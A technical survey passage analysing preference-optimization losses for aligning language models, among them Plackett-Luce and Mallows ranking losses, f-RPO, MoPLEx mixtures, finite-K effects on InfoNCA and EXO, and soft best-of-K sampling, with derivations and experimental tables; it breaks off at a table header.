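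A simpler approximation, used as a baseline, estimates the position of response $j$ as $1 + \sum_{i\neq j}\sigma(\alpha(a_i - a_j))$ with $\alpha = 25$. At the start of training, every estimated position is equal, and the gradient on each response is proportional to the average credit minus its own. The reverse KL loss gives the same kind of first step, with rewards in place of credits, but the two soon diverge. A difference of 0.2 between two scores gives $\sigma(5) = 0.993$, so the pair contributes almost no further gradient, whether its order is right or wrong. This limits how far training widens the margins once the order is correct, but it also leaves badly misordered pairs uncorrected.

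Training on a metric of this kind fits the policy to an order rather than a distribution, so it doesn't correspond to minimizing a KL divergence, and the result can't be described by a temperature. Zhao and colleagues report better ranking accuracy than with Bradley-Terry losses, but the loss optimizes ranking accuracy, and a policy can order a fixed list correctly with probability margins too small to affect what it writes.

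### Other models of how people choose

Tang and Feng keep maximum likelihood but change the model of how the annotator chooses. Their method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, works with any choice model whose probabilities depend on the responses only through their rewards and whose likelihood has a usable gradient. With the multinomial logit model (economists' term for softmax choice), the likelihood is the first Plackett-Luce factor when the annotator picks a single best response, and the product of the first $k$ factors when the annotator ranks the top $k$.

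A softmax choice model ignores similarity between responses, which is one reason to want alternatives. Suppose two of three responses, A and A′, are near copies. Half of the annotators rank B first, and the other half rank both copies above B. Training on pairs correctly gives A and B equal scores. Training on the first choice alone gives B twice the weight $e^a$ of A, because B is ranked first half the time and the copies split the other half. The full Plackett-Luce loss gives B only 0.78 times the weight of A, because the copies are always ranked next to each other and B comes last half the time. Responses sampled from one model for the same prompt are often near copies, so this case is common. Tang and Feng mention nested logit, a model from economics with correlated noise that would fit such data better, but do not build a loss from it.

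The alternative they do build is a Mallows model. It assumes a central ranking and makes every other ranking less likely the further it lies from the centre, by a factor $\phi < 1$ per unit of distance. Tang and Feng use a distance called the reverse major index. For a full ranking of four responses their loss is

$$-\log\phi(x)\,\big[3\,\sigma(a_2 - a_1) + 2\,\sigma(a_3 - a_2) + \sigma(a_4 - a_3)\big].$$

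Each sigmoid smoothly approximates whether the policy puts a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and mistakes near the top of the ranking add more to the loss. For four responses, the first gradient is −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, apart from the factor $-\log\phi$. The loss uses the whole ranking, but this first step is the same as that of InfoNCA with a hard label.

The Mallows loss handles disagreement differently from Plackett-Luce. If a share $P$ of people prefer the first of two responses and the policy's margin is $m$, the average loss is proportional to

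$$P\,\sigma(-m) + (1-P)\,\sigma(m) = P - (2P-1)\,\sigma(m).$$

The expected loss falls as $m$ grows whenever $P$ exceeds one half. A 51% majority therefore has the same optimum as a unanimous one, an infinite margin, while Plackett-Luce would stop at a margin of 0.04. Maximum likelihood under a Mallows model is still a forward KL over rankings, but the model describes only the order of the responses, so it cannot represent the sizes of the preferences. The loss is bounded, however, so a few mislabelled rankings cannot dominate a batch. This suits rankings made by sorting reward scores, where the frequencies carry no information, but it suits opinion questions badly.

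### Ranked f-divergences

Haldar and colleagues construct a different kind of loss, f-RPO, from two distributions over responses. $\mathcal{D}^+$ draws mainly from high ranks, and $\mathcal{D}^-$ draws from lower ranks. With their recommended weights and four responses, the best response makes up half of $\mathcal{D}^+$ and the worst makes up 64% of $\mathcal{D}^-$. Training fits the scaled log-ratio $a = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$ to estimate how different the two distributions are.

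The names of the divergences need care here. At its optimum the loss measures a divergence between $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$, and the data fix that quantity. It does not measure the distance from the policy to a target. For the version they call reverse KL, a response contributes $\mathcal{D}^+(y)\,e^{-a} + \mathcal{D}^-(y)\,a$, which is smallest at $a = \log R(y)$ with $R = \mathcal{D}^+/\mathcal{D}^-$. Up to a constant, the minimum of the loss is $-\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^-\|\mathcal{D}^+)$. The policy that results is

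$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \mu(y|x)\,R(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

This differs from the usual target policy, as the case of pairs shows. Let $F(y)$ be the share of responses from the sampling distribution that score no higher than $y$. The better of two random draws has density proportional to $2F$ and the worse to $2(1-F)$, so their ratio is $R = F/(1-F)$. A response at the median has $R = 1$, one at the 90th percentile has $R = 9$, and one at the 99th has $R = 99$. With rankings of four and their weights, the ratios at the same percentiles are 1.2, 16 and 195. The effective reward depends only on a response's percentile, so training pushes the policy equally hard on a prompt where all answers are about equally good and on one where the best answers are far better than the rest.

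The formula also has a problem at small $\beta$. If the candidates come from the reference model and quality varies continuously, the total weight in the pairwise case is $\int_0^1 (F/(1-F))^{1/\beta}\,dF$, which is infinite whenever $\beta \le 1$, so the formula doesn't define a probability distribution. With finitely many texts the total is finite, but the highest-ranked texts dominate it. Yet Haldar and colleagues need a small $\beta$ for their other guarantee, that the trained policy gives higher-ranked responses higher probability. For example, if the reference model is ten times as likely to write the worse of two neighbouring responses, the trained policy favours the better one only if the gap in $a$ between them exceeds $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

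Their total variation version has no finite optimum. Each response contributes $\frac{1}{2}\sigma(a)\,(\mathcal{D}^- - \mathcal{D}^+)$, so training raises every response with $R > 1$ as far as it can and lowers the others. The theorem that the order survives holds only in the weak sense that no pair is reversed, since all responses on the same side of $R = 1$ end up tied. Haldar and colleagues find that total variation and reverse KL do best among the divergences they tried. Early stopping must account for part of this result, as it does for the other losses that lack a finite optimum.

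### Annotators who disagree

Losses that use a single Plackett-Luce model assume that one set of rewards explains everyone's rankings, and that differences between annotators are noise. When groups of people want different things, the fitted model can give the highest score to a response that no group ranked first. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. By symmetry, A and C get the same score. Maximizing the likelihood gives B a weight $e^a$ that is $\sqrt{2}$ times theirs. The fitted model then predicts that B is ranked first 41% of the time, although nobody ranked it first. At $b = 1$ the policy's odds of B over A rise by a factor of 1.4, and at $b = 0.1$ they rise by a factor of 32. A developer may be content with this compromise, but it results from the model's assumptions.

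*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection by fitting several Plackett-Luce models at once. Each group gets its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights on top of a shared language model. The procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each ranking came from each group and training every adapter on all rankings, weighted by those probabilities. The groups can be people or criteria. In UltraFeedback, the four-response dataset used for InfoNCA, the best and worst responses by truthfulness have almost the same helpfulness scores, so one reward cannot reproduce both rankings.

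Short rankings limit how many groups can be recovered. Li and colleagues adapt a 2016 theorem that $k$ groups are unidentifiable from rankings of $m$ responses when $m \le 2k-1$, meaning that two different mixtures can produce the same data. For example, one population might be split evenly between the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C, and another between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of only three responses at a time look the same for both populations. Pairs are too short to identify even two groups, and the four responses in UltraFeedback are too few to identify three. In a synthetic test with a small model, pairwise data gave results no better than random guessing for three or four groups, while longer rankings recovered them.

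Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings without further annotation by sampling extra responses from the base model and placing them, unordered, below the ranked ones. A second theorem states that the mixture becomes identifiable if there are at least $k$ extra responses with distinct scores in every group. The theorem applies to data in which any response, including the extra ones, could have appeared among the ranked ones. In the constructed data, however, the extra responses always go at the bottom, whoever the annotator was. Two mixtures that produce identical original rankings therefore still produce identical lengthened ones, and any distinction between them comes from the assumption that base-model answers are worse. Li and colleagues tested that assumption with a trained ranking model, which put 81% of the extra responses below the existing ones.

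Scoring longer lists of responses for several groups takes a lot of computation, so MoPLEx computes only a few scores exactly and estimates the rest with a linear approximation around those few responses. Li and colleagues report a squared relative error under 5% on models of up to 34 billion parameters. The largest value, 4.8%, corresponds to a typical error of about 22% in the score itself. For responses whose embeddings (the vectors that the model reads) are within 5% of each other, the typical error is about 3%.

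MoPLEx improved the accuracy of assigning rankings to groups by 43.7% on average, and the accuracy of predicting rankings by 15.2%, over baselines with a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Some of this gain may have little to do with the extra responses. The theorems cover a single set of responses, but an adapter learns from thousands of prompts, and a group's consistent preference for short or cautious answers forms a pattern across prompts that no single ranking contains.

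## What a small number of responses distorts

Training runs use small candidate sets, which the limit theorems do not cover. EXO and InfoNCA still have the same optimum with small sets, provided the model can represent the target policy. If it can't, the optimum depends on the number of responses, $K$. Small sets also change the target of some closely related losses, and they leave most prompts with no example of a rare good answer.

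### Why two candidates are enough for the optimum

Suppose the policy softmax equals the reward softmax on every set of $K$ candidates, for some $K \ge 2$. Write $a(y) = b\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\mu(y|x))$ and take two responses $y$ and $y'$ from the same set. Dividing one share by the other removes the sums in the denominators:

$$e^{a(y) - a(y')} = e^{(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))/\tau}.$$

Any two responses that $\mu$ can produce appear together in some set, so this holds for every pair. The difference $a(y) - r(x,y)/\tau$ is therefore the same number $c(x)$ for all responses. By the earlier derivation of the total temperature, the policy then equals the target policy. With $K = 1$ the argument fails, because both softmaxes equal 1 whatever the policy is.

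Averaged over all candidate sets, both KL losses are thus zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Ji and colleagues find the same stopping point from the gradient, which is zero when the two softmaxes agree.

The proof requires a match on every set of responses, but a dataset usually has only one set per prompt. A perfect match on that set fixes $K-1$ differences between log-ratios and does not constrain the log-ratios of unsampled responses. If a prompt has two sets, each leaves its own constant undetermined unless they share a response. The values left undetermined depend on how the network generalizes from other prompts, which no theorem about $K$ covers.

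Statisticians met this problem earlier, when fitting models of the form $p(y|x) = e^{s(x,y)}/Z(x)$ with too many possible $y$ to sum over. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) avoids the sum by training the model to tell a real example from samples of a known noise distribution. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares two versions. The ranking version subtracts the noise log-probability from each score, then applies a single softmax over the real example and $K$ noise samples. When the noise distribution is $\mu$, this is InfoNCA's loss with a one-hot label. The binary version classifies each response separately as real or noise.

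They prove that the ranking estimate converges to the true distribution as the number of training examples grows, for any fixed number of noise samples, even one. The binary estimate also needs either $Z(x)$ to be the same for every prompt or the model to be flexible enough to absorb the differences. Their counterexample has two prompts, two possible answers, and normalizers of 4 and 6. For the first prompt, the true odds of the first answer to the second are 1 to 3, but binary NCE converges to odds of 3 to 7, however many noise samples it uses.

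A consistent estimator can still use data inefficiently when $K$ is small. Ma and Collins show that, in the limit of many examples and for large enough $K$, the error exceeds that of full maximum likelihood by at most a constant over $\sqrt{K}$ for the ranking version and a constant over $K$ for the binary version. These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they don't establish that the binary version is more efficient. In simulations, the ranking version became less sensitive to $K$ as the dataset grew.

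Ma and Collins trained small recurrent language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, with 200 to 1,600 noise words per example, far more than the number of responses alignment methods use. As the number of noise words increased over that range, the smallest model's test perplexity under the ranking loss fell from 113.8 to 110.6, compared with 111.5 under maximum likelihood. They sampled the noise words by overall word frequency, which matches the answer much more crudely than a fine-tuned model's own responses do, so the numbers don't carry over to $K = 4$.

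### When the model cannot represent the target

Each example in NCE contains a real sample from the distribution to be learned. Nobody can sample from the target policy $\pi^*$, so Chen and colleagues derive InfoNCA from a hypothetical experiment in which one of the $K$ candidates comes from $\pi^*$, the other $K-1$ come from $\mu$, and the order is random. By Bayes' rule, candidate $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$ with probability $p_i$, its reward softmax probability. The policy softmax $q_i$ is the model's estimate of this probability, and the loss is the average of $-\log q_i$ at the true position.

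With $b = 1$, write $w_i = \pi_\theta(y_i|x)/\mu(y_i|x)$ and put the target draw first. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log w_1 + \log\sum_{j=1}^K w_j\Big].$$

The first term is an average over $\pi^*$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$. So

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\mu) + \log K + \mathbb{E}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^K w_j\Big).$$

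The first term is the forward KL, which is the objective in the theory. The next two terms don't depend on the policy, but the last one does. As $K$ grows, the average of the $w_j$ tends to 1 and its logarithm to 0, which recovers the limit theorem. At finite $K$ the last term remains, so a policy that minimizes the sum need not minimize the forward KL.

Comparing whole candidate sets shows what the last term does. Let $M^*$ be the distribution over sets in the imaginary experiment, and $M_\theta$ the distribution if the special draw came from $\pi_\theta$ instead. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the gap between the two policies into a part visible in the set as a whole and a part visible in which candidate is special:

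$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(M^*\|M_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{M^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\big].$$

InfoNCA minimizes only the last part, so its KL loss never exceeds the full forward KL. For large $K$, the part it misses is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(M^*\|M_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2K}\sum_y\frac{(\pi^*(y|x) - \pi_\theta(y|x))^2}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

Both this expression and its gradient are zero at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$, so the optimum is unchanged when the policy can match the target. Elsewhere, dividing by $\mu$ makes the missing part largest for errors on responses that the reference model rarely generates, so a small $K$ weakens the penalty on those errors most.

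Real training also differs from the imaginary experiment because all its candidates come from $\mu$. To reproduce the experiment, each set should count in proportion to $\hat Z/Z(x)$, where $\hat Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the $K$ candidates. Because $Z(x)$ is unknown, Chen and colleagues replace it with $\hat Z$, which gives every set a weight of 1. A set of four poor answers then counts as much as a set that includes an excellent one.

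A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the rewards are 0, 0 and 4, and $\tau = b = 1$. Suppose also that the policy must change the odds of C over B and of B over A by the same factor, so it can't raise C without raising B relative to A. The table gives the optimal policy's probabilities, in percent, under three versions of the forward loss.

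| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 |
| Target policy | 39.1 | 25.4 | 35.5 |
| Forward loss, $K \to \infty$ | 16.1 | 71.4 | 12.5 |
| $K = 2$, sets weighted by $\hat Z$ | 33.4 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
| $K = 2$, sets weighted equally | 57.1 | 41.7 | 1.2 |

In the limit, the policy puts a lot of probability on B in order to cover C. With two candidates it puts less on B, and with two candidates and equal weights it barely differs from the reference model, because most pairs contain only A and B and so require no change. The restriction is artificial, and the mean-seeking policy in the third row is not very desirable either, but the example shows that $K$ and the weighting can matter as much as the divergence.

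A trainer could restore the weighting by multiplying each set's loss by $\hat Z$, since the missing factor $1/Z(x)$ only changes how much each prompt counts. At low reward temperatures, however, equal weights are the better choice because they are much more stable, though less faithful to the theory. With $\tau = 0.1$, multiplying by $\hat Z$ would make the weights of two sets whose best rewards differ by 1 differ by a factor of about 22,000, and a few sets would dominate the whole run.

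The reverse loss depends on $K$ in the same way. The matching identity for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ weights each set by the average of its $w_j$, but EXO weights all sets equally. The two weightings are the same at the start of training, because the policy is still the reference model and every $w_j$ is 1, and they diverge as the policy moves away from the reference model.

### Importance sampling from a handful of draws

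The softmaxes are an instance of importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. To estimate the average of $f(y)$ under $\pi^*$, one draws $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from $\mu$ and averages $w^*_i f(y_i)$, where $w^* = \pi^*/\mu = e^{r/\beta}/Z$. This estimate is correct on average at any $K$, but it needs $Z$. Dividing the weights by their sum cancels $Z$ and gives the self-normalized estimate $\sum_i p_i f(y_i)$, where the weights $p_i$ are the reward softmax at $\tau = \beta$. EXO's loss applies the same normalization to as few as four candidates.

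Self-normalization biases this estimate, as it does the four-candidate loss. To leading order, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i f(y_i)\Big] - F \approx -\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[w^*(y)\,(f(y) - F)\big], \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f(y)].$$

The bias in the estimated mean of $f$ shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and it is negative when $f$ is high where the weights are high. When $f$ is the reward, a small set of responses underestimates how much reward the target policy earns.

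This bias does not contradict the exact match proved above. When the policy equals the target, the policy softmax and the reward softmax have the same error on every set, so the errors cancel. Ma and Collins make the same distinction for language models. An older method approximates the gradient of the log-likelihood by importance sampling, and its bias vanishes only as $K$ goes to infinity, while the ranking loss looks almost the same but is consistent at any $K$.

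The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted draws that a weighted set is equivalent to. For the reward softmax it is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. Four responses with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1 are equivalent to 2.1 draws at $\tau = 1$ and 1.0 at $\tau = 0.1$, where the best response has nearly all the weight. On average over many sets, $K$ draws from $\mu$ are equivalent to about $K/\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w^*)^2]$ draws from the target.

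Guessing at random which of $K$ candidates came from the target $\pi^*$ gives a loss of $\log K$, and a perfect guess gives a loss of zero. The loss can therefore improve on random guessing by at most $\log K$, which is 0.69 for two candidates, 1.39 for four and 2.08 for eight. If $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\mu)$, the distance of the target from the reference model $\mu$, is larger than $\log K$, no loss on a single set can measure all of it.

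The ceiling makes large reward differences hard to learn because the labels saturate. If $\tau = 1$ and the sample contains one good response and three with reward 0, the good response's label is 0.980 when its reward is 5 and 0.9999 when its reward is 10. The labels differ by only 0.02, while the target policy's odds differ by a factor of 148. The ceiling does not cap the policy's log-ratios, which can still reach any size if training runs long enough.

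### The soft best-of-K distribution

Imagine a system that draws $K$ responses from the reference model at answering time and picks one at random with the reward softmax as the probabilities. The result follows the soft best-of-$K$ distribution, $P_K$. Letting $\tau$ go to zero turns this into ordinary best-of-$K$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives its exact form:

$$P_K(y|x) = \mu(y|x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{\frac{1}{K}\big(e^{r(x,y)/\tau} + \sum_{j=2}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)/\tau}\big)}\right],$$

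where the average is over the other $K-1$ draws. Those draws only add to the denominator, so the fraction is at most $K$. A response can never become more than $K$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, however high its reward.

In the earlier two-response example, the target policy raises the probability of the better response from 0.1 to 0.45, but soft best-of-2 raises it only to 0.17 and soft best-of-4 to 0.25.

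Some training losses are minimized at $P_K$ instead of $\pi^*$. The simplest is reward-weighted likelihood, $-\sum_i p_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$. Averaged over candidate sets, response $y$ receives total weight $P_K(y|x)$, so the loss is the cross-entropy between $P_K$ and the policy, and its minimum is at $\pi_\theta = P_K$. InfoNCA differs only in replacing $\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$ inside the logarithm with the policy softmax. This softmax has the same finite-sample error as the labels $p_i$, so the errors cancel in InfoNCA but not in reward-weighted likelihood.

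With hard selection, the same loss is supervised fine-tuning on the best of $n$ samples. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) tested this and found only marginal improvement over the reference model, although the method is valid in theory. The paper attributes this to data inefficiency, which is plausible because the method generates and scores $n$ responses but learns from only one.

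NCA, the sibling of InfoNCA that judges each response separately, has the same target for a less obvious reason. Its loss for one set is $-\sum_i\big[p_i\log\sigma(a_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-a_i)\big]$. Averaged over sets, this becomes

$$-\sum_y\Big[P_K(y|x)\log\sigma(a(y)) + \mu(y|x)\log\big(1 - \sigma(a(y))\big)\Big].$$

Each term is smallest when $\sigma(a) = P_K/(P_K + \mu)$, or equivalently $e^{a} = P_K/\mu$. With $b = 1$, $e^a$ is $\pi_\theta/\mu$, so the optimal policy is $P_K$. Chen and colleagues prove that NCA's optimum is the target policy, but their proof uses the true normalizer $Z(x)$, while their training loss estimates it from the $K$ candidates. They make the same substitution in InfoNCA, where it does not change the optimum.

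When $b$ is below 1, no policy fits NCA unless all rewards are equal, because the formula would require $\pi_\theta = \mu\,(P_K/\mu)^{1/b}$, and these values otherwise sum to more than one. Ma and Collins found the same normalizer condition for binary NCE. The cap on the log-ratio also rises to $(\log K)/b$. At the default $b = 0.01$ and $K = 4$, the cap is 139, far beyond what training reaches, so the $K$-fold limit matters for NCA only when $b$ is close to 1.

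How fast $P_K$ approaches the target determines how much of this matters. The soft best-of-$n$ paper proves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|P_K) \le \log\Big(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{K}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is the variance of $e^{r/\tau}$ under the reference model divided by the square of its mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, it follows that the divergence is at most $\epsilon$ whenever $\tau \ge 1/\log(1 + 4K\epsilon)$. For a divergence of 0.1 this requires a temperature of 1.05 at $K = 4$, 0.70 at $K = 8$ and 0.25 at $K = 128$. At a temperature of 1, the reward can change the odds between the worst and the best response by a factor of only 2.7, so with four candidates the guarantee covers only gentle adjustments.

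The paper also claims that the $1/K$ rate cannot be improved, but this claim fails when checked on the paper's own example. For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1, the paper's explicit formula gives a divergence of 0.214 at $K = 1$. But soft best-of-1 is the reference model, whose divergence from the target is 0.111. Direct calculation for larger $K$ gives the following:

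| $K$ | Upper bound | Actual $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|P_K)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.0066 |
| 8 | 0.026 | 0.0015 |

The bound holds, but the divergence falls as $1/K^2$, or about fourfold each time $K$ doubles. This is because the relative error in each probability shrinks like $1/K$, and KL divergence is quadratic in small errors. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute errors, halves with each doubling here, so the paper's lower bound of a constant over $\sqrt{K}$ can't be right. The faster rate applies only once $K$ is large compared with $\mathrm{CV}^2$, which can be very large when good responses are rare.

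Hard selection has a temperature of zero, so the only target it can approach is the single best response. The soft best-of-$n$ paper illustrates the distortion with three responses that have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 changes the probabilities to 0.316, 0.498 and 0.185, which gives an average reward of 0.239 at a KL divergence of 0.42 from the reference. The exponentially reweighted policy with the same average reward has a KL divergence of only 0.21. Much of best-of-4's divergence comes from raising the probability of the mediocre second response, which is selected whenever it appears and the third does not.

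### Rare good responses

Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are good, with reward 5, and the rest have reward 0. At $\beta = 1$ the normalizer is $0.99 + 0.01 \times e^5 \approx 2.474$, so the target policy gives good answers a total probability of $1.484/2.474$, or 60%. The table shows the total probability that soft best-of-$K$ gives them.

| $K$ | Sets with no good answer | Good answers under soft best-of-$K$ | $K$-fold cap |
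|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 7.4% | 8% |
| 32 | 72.5% | 23.1% | 32% |
| 128 | 27.6% | 46.3% | 100% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 56.9% | 100% |

With four candidates, the share of good answers is already close to its maximum, because 96% of sets contain no good answer and a good answer wins nearly every set that contains one. A higher reward for good answers would barely increase their share. The leading-order formula for the bias in this share is $-14.3/K$. At $K = 512$ it predicts a shortfall of 2.8 percentage points, close to the actual 3.1. At $K = 4$ it predicts an impossible −360 points, so describing the bias as "of order $1/K$" means little for sets this small.

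EXO and InfoNCA have the right optimum here at every $K$, since a policy that gives good answers 60% probability matches all sets exactly. But they get little training signal. In a set of four equally bad answers, the reward softmax and the policy softmax are both uniform at the start of training, so neither loss has any gradient. If all 64,000 prompts in a dataset behaved like this one, about 2,500 would have a set with both a good and a bad answer.

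The loss values show the same shortage. The forward KL between the target and the reference model is 2.09, which is above the ceiling of $\log 4 = 1.39$ for sets of four responses. In Chen and colleagues' thought experiment, sets of four would capture 0.76 of that 2.09. With real candidates and equal weights, the average loss at the start of training is 0.05.

The uninformative sets also interfere later in training. As the network learns from the informative sets to raise the probability of good answers, it will also raise the probability of some bad answers that resemble them. In the other 96% of sets, the loss then pulls the four log-ratios back toward equality. This is correct for those answers, but it also limits the increase for good answers if the model can't separate good from bad perfectly. Sets with a good answer get 4% of the total weight under equal weighting, and would get 61%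 under weighting by $\hat Z$.

The effective sample size of an individual set does not reveal the problem. When all four rewards are equal, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ is 4, its best possible value. Over the whole reference distribution, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w^*)^2]$ is about 36, so it takes about 36 draws from the reference model to match one draw from the target. A better diagnostic for a real dataset is to score a few hundred responses to each of a small sample of prompts and check how often the best response scores far above the best of a random four.

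Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved in 2018 that importance sampling needs roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\mu)}$ draws, provided that $\log w^*$ varies little under the target distribution. Fewer draws usually miss the region where the target puts its probability, and more draws give a good estimate. Doubling the KL divergence squares the number of draws needed.

In the rare-answer example, $e^{2.09}$ is about 8, yet soft best-of-8 gives good answers only 7.4% of the time. The condition fails because $\log w^*$ has a standard deviation of 2.4 under the target, with values of 4.1 for good answers and −0.9 for bad ones. Adding one standard deviation to the exponent raises the estimate to about 94 draws, which fits the table better. If the reward were 50 instead of 5, the target would consist almost entirely of good answers, so the condition would hold. $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ would then equal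 100, and 100 draws contain one good answer on average.

Lowering the total temperature raises the KL divergence of the target and therefore the number of draws required. Longer answers can do the same. Suppose an answer has ten steps, each independently correct with probability 0.63, and is good only if every step is correct. Then about 1% of answers are good, and the best of four is good about 4% of the time. Drawing four versions of each step and keeping a correct one, if there is one, would produce a good answer 83% of the time with the same amount of generated text. The soft best-of-$n$ paper studies a simplified model in which the reward adds up over independent parts, and likewise finds that selecting among whole blocks becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer. Selecting by step requires a reward for each step, which a model that scores only finished responses does not provide.

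## Whether extra responses improve the trained model

Increasing the number of responses per prompt, $K$, leaves the optimum of EXO and InfoNCA unchanged but gives the model more to learn from. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 mostly find a modest gain from raising $K$ from two to four or five. Beyond that the results disagree, and many of the differences are no larger than the noise in the judging.

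### InfoNCA on UltraFeedback

In early 2024, Chen and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B for one pass over UltraFeedback, using all four responses to each prompt. They used QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights and trains only a small adapter. Their DPO baseline followed the Zephyr project, which pairs the highest-rated response with one chosen at random from the other three and discards the remaining two. Two other DPO variants used all four responses, either by pairing the best with each of the others or by summing the loss over all six pairs.

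The table also includes KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and IPO, which gives pairs a finite target margin. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates judged by GPT-4 on the older version of the benchmark. The last column is the percentage of comparisons on MT-bench prompts in which people preferred the model's answer to the DPO baseline's.

| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | People, vs DPO |
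|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6.45 | 85.20 | |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93 | |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62 | |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA scored highest on both GPT-4 benchmarks. On AlpacaEval and with human raters, using all six pairs did slightly worse than discarding half the data, and on MT-bench it did about the same. Pairing the best response with each of the others did worse than the baseline on MT-bench, but on AlpacaEval and with human raters it beat the baseline and came close to InfoNCA.

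Chen and colleagues attribute InfoNCA's better results to its guarantee of convergence to the target policy, which losses summed over pairs lack. This explanation is doubtful at their default settings because, with one-hot labels, no finite policy minimizes either kind of loss. The policy softmax also stays nearly uniform, so InfoNCA raises the likelihood of the best response with weight 0.75 and lowers that of each other response with weight 0.25. DPO on the three pairs does the same with weights 1.5 and 0.5. The two gradients therefore point in almost the same direction, and the optimizer, a variant of Adam, removes most of the difference in their size.

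If both runs used the default $b$, the 0.41-point gap between them on MT-bench must come mostly from something else. It could come from the number of updates, since three separate pairs per prompt would give DPO three times as many in one pass. It could also be noise, because MT-bench has only 80 questions.

### What the K ablation isolates

Chen and colleagues also varied $K$ directly. They always kept the highest-rated response and changed how many of the others the loss included. MT-bench scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100.

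| $K$ | MT-bench, InfoNCA | MT-bench, NCA | AlpacaEval, InfoNCA | AlpacaEval, NCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

The average rises by 1.6 points, and no column is lower at $K=4$ than at $K=2$. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 90% has a standard error of about one point, and none of the AlpacaEval changes is clearly larger than chance. The most reliable evidence is that the columns agree in direction and that the larger $K$ also did better in further runs across several values of $\tau$ and $b$.

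The winner is the same at every $K$, so the extra responses cannot improve it. With one-hot labels and a small $b$, the average first step also has the same direction at every $K$, raising the probability of the best response and lowering that of a typical other response. The extra responses make the gradient less noisy because it averages over two or three losers instead of using one chosen at random.

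Drawing more candidates from the reference model and taking the best is different, because a larger $K$ also gives a better winner. If quality varies continuously, the best of $K$ random draws has an average percentile of $100K/(K+1)$, and the remaining draws average half that percentile.

| $K$ | Best response | Average of the others | Gap | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
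| 4 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 8 | 89 | 44 | 44 | 78 |
| 16 | 94 | 47 | 47 | 88 |

The gap between the best response and the average of the others can never exceed 50 points, and with four responses it is already 40. That is reason enough to expect diminishing returns from adding responses to a loss that contrasts the best one with all the rest. The gap between the best and worst responses in a long list is much wider, so a loss that uses only those two is a strong baseline.

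### Lists of up to eight

Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned T5 model with 770 million parameters, for a summarization task and for Anthropic's dialogue data. On summarization, they varied the number of responses per prompt used in training. DPO on all pairs, the Plackett-Luce loss and their own LiPO-λ all did better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the number grew.

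Their main comparison keeps the list size at eight and varies the loss. The table gives the percentage of wins against the text in the dataset, as judged separately by the 11-billion-parameter reward model that labelled the training data and by PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not used in training.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
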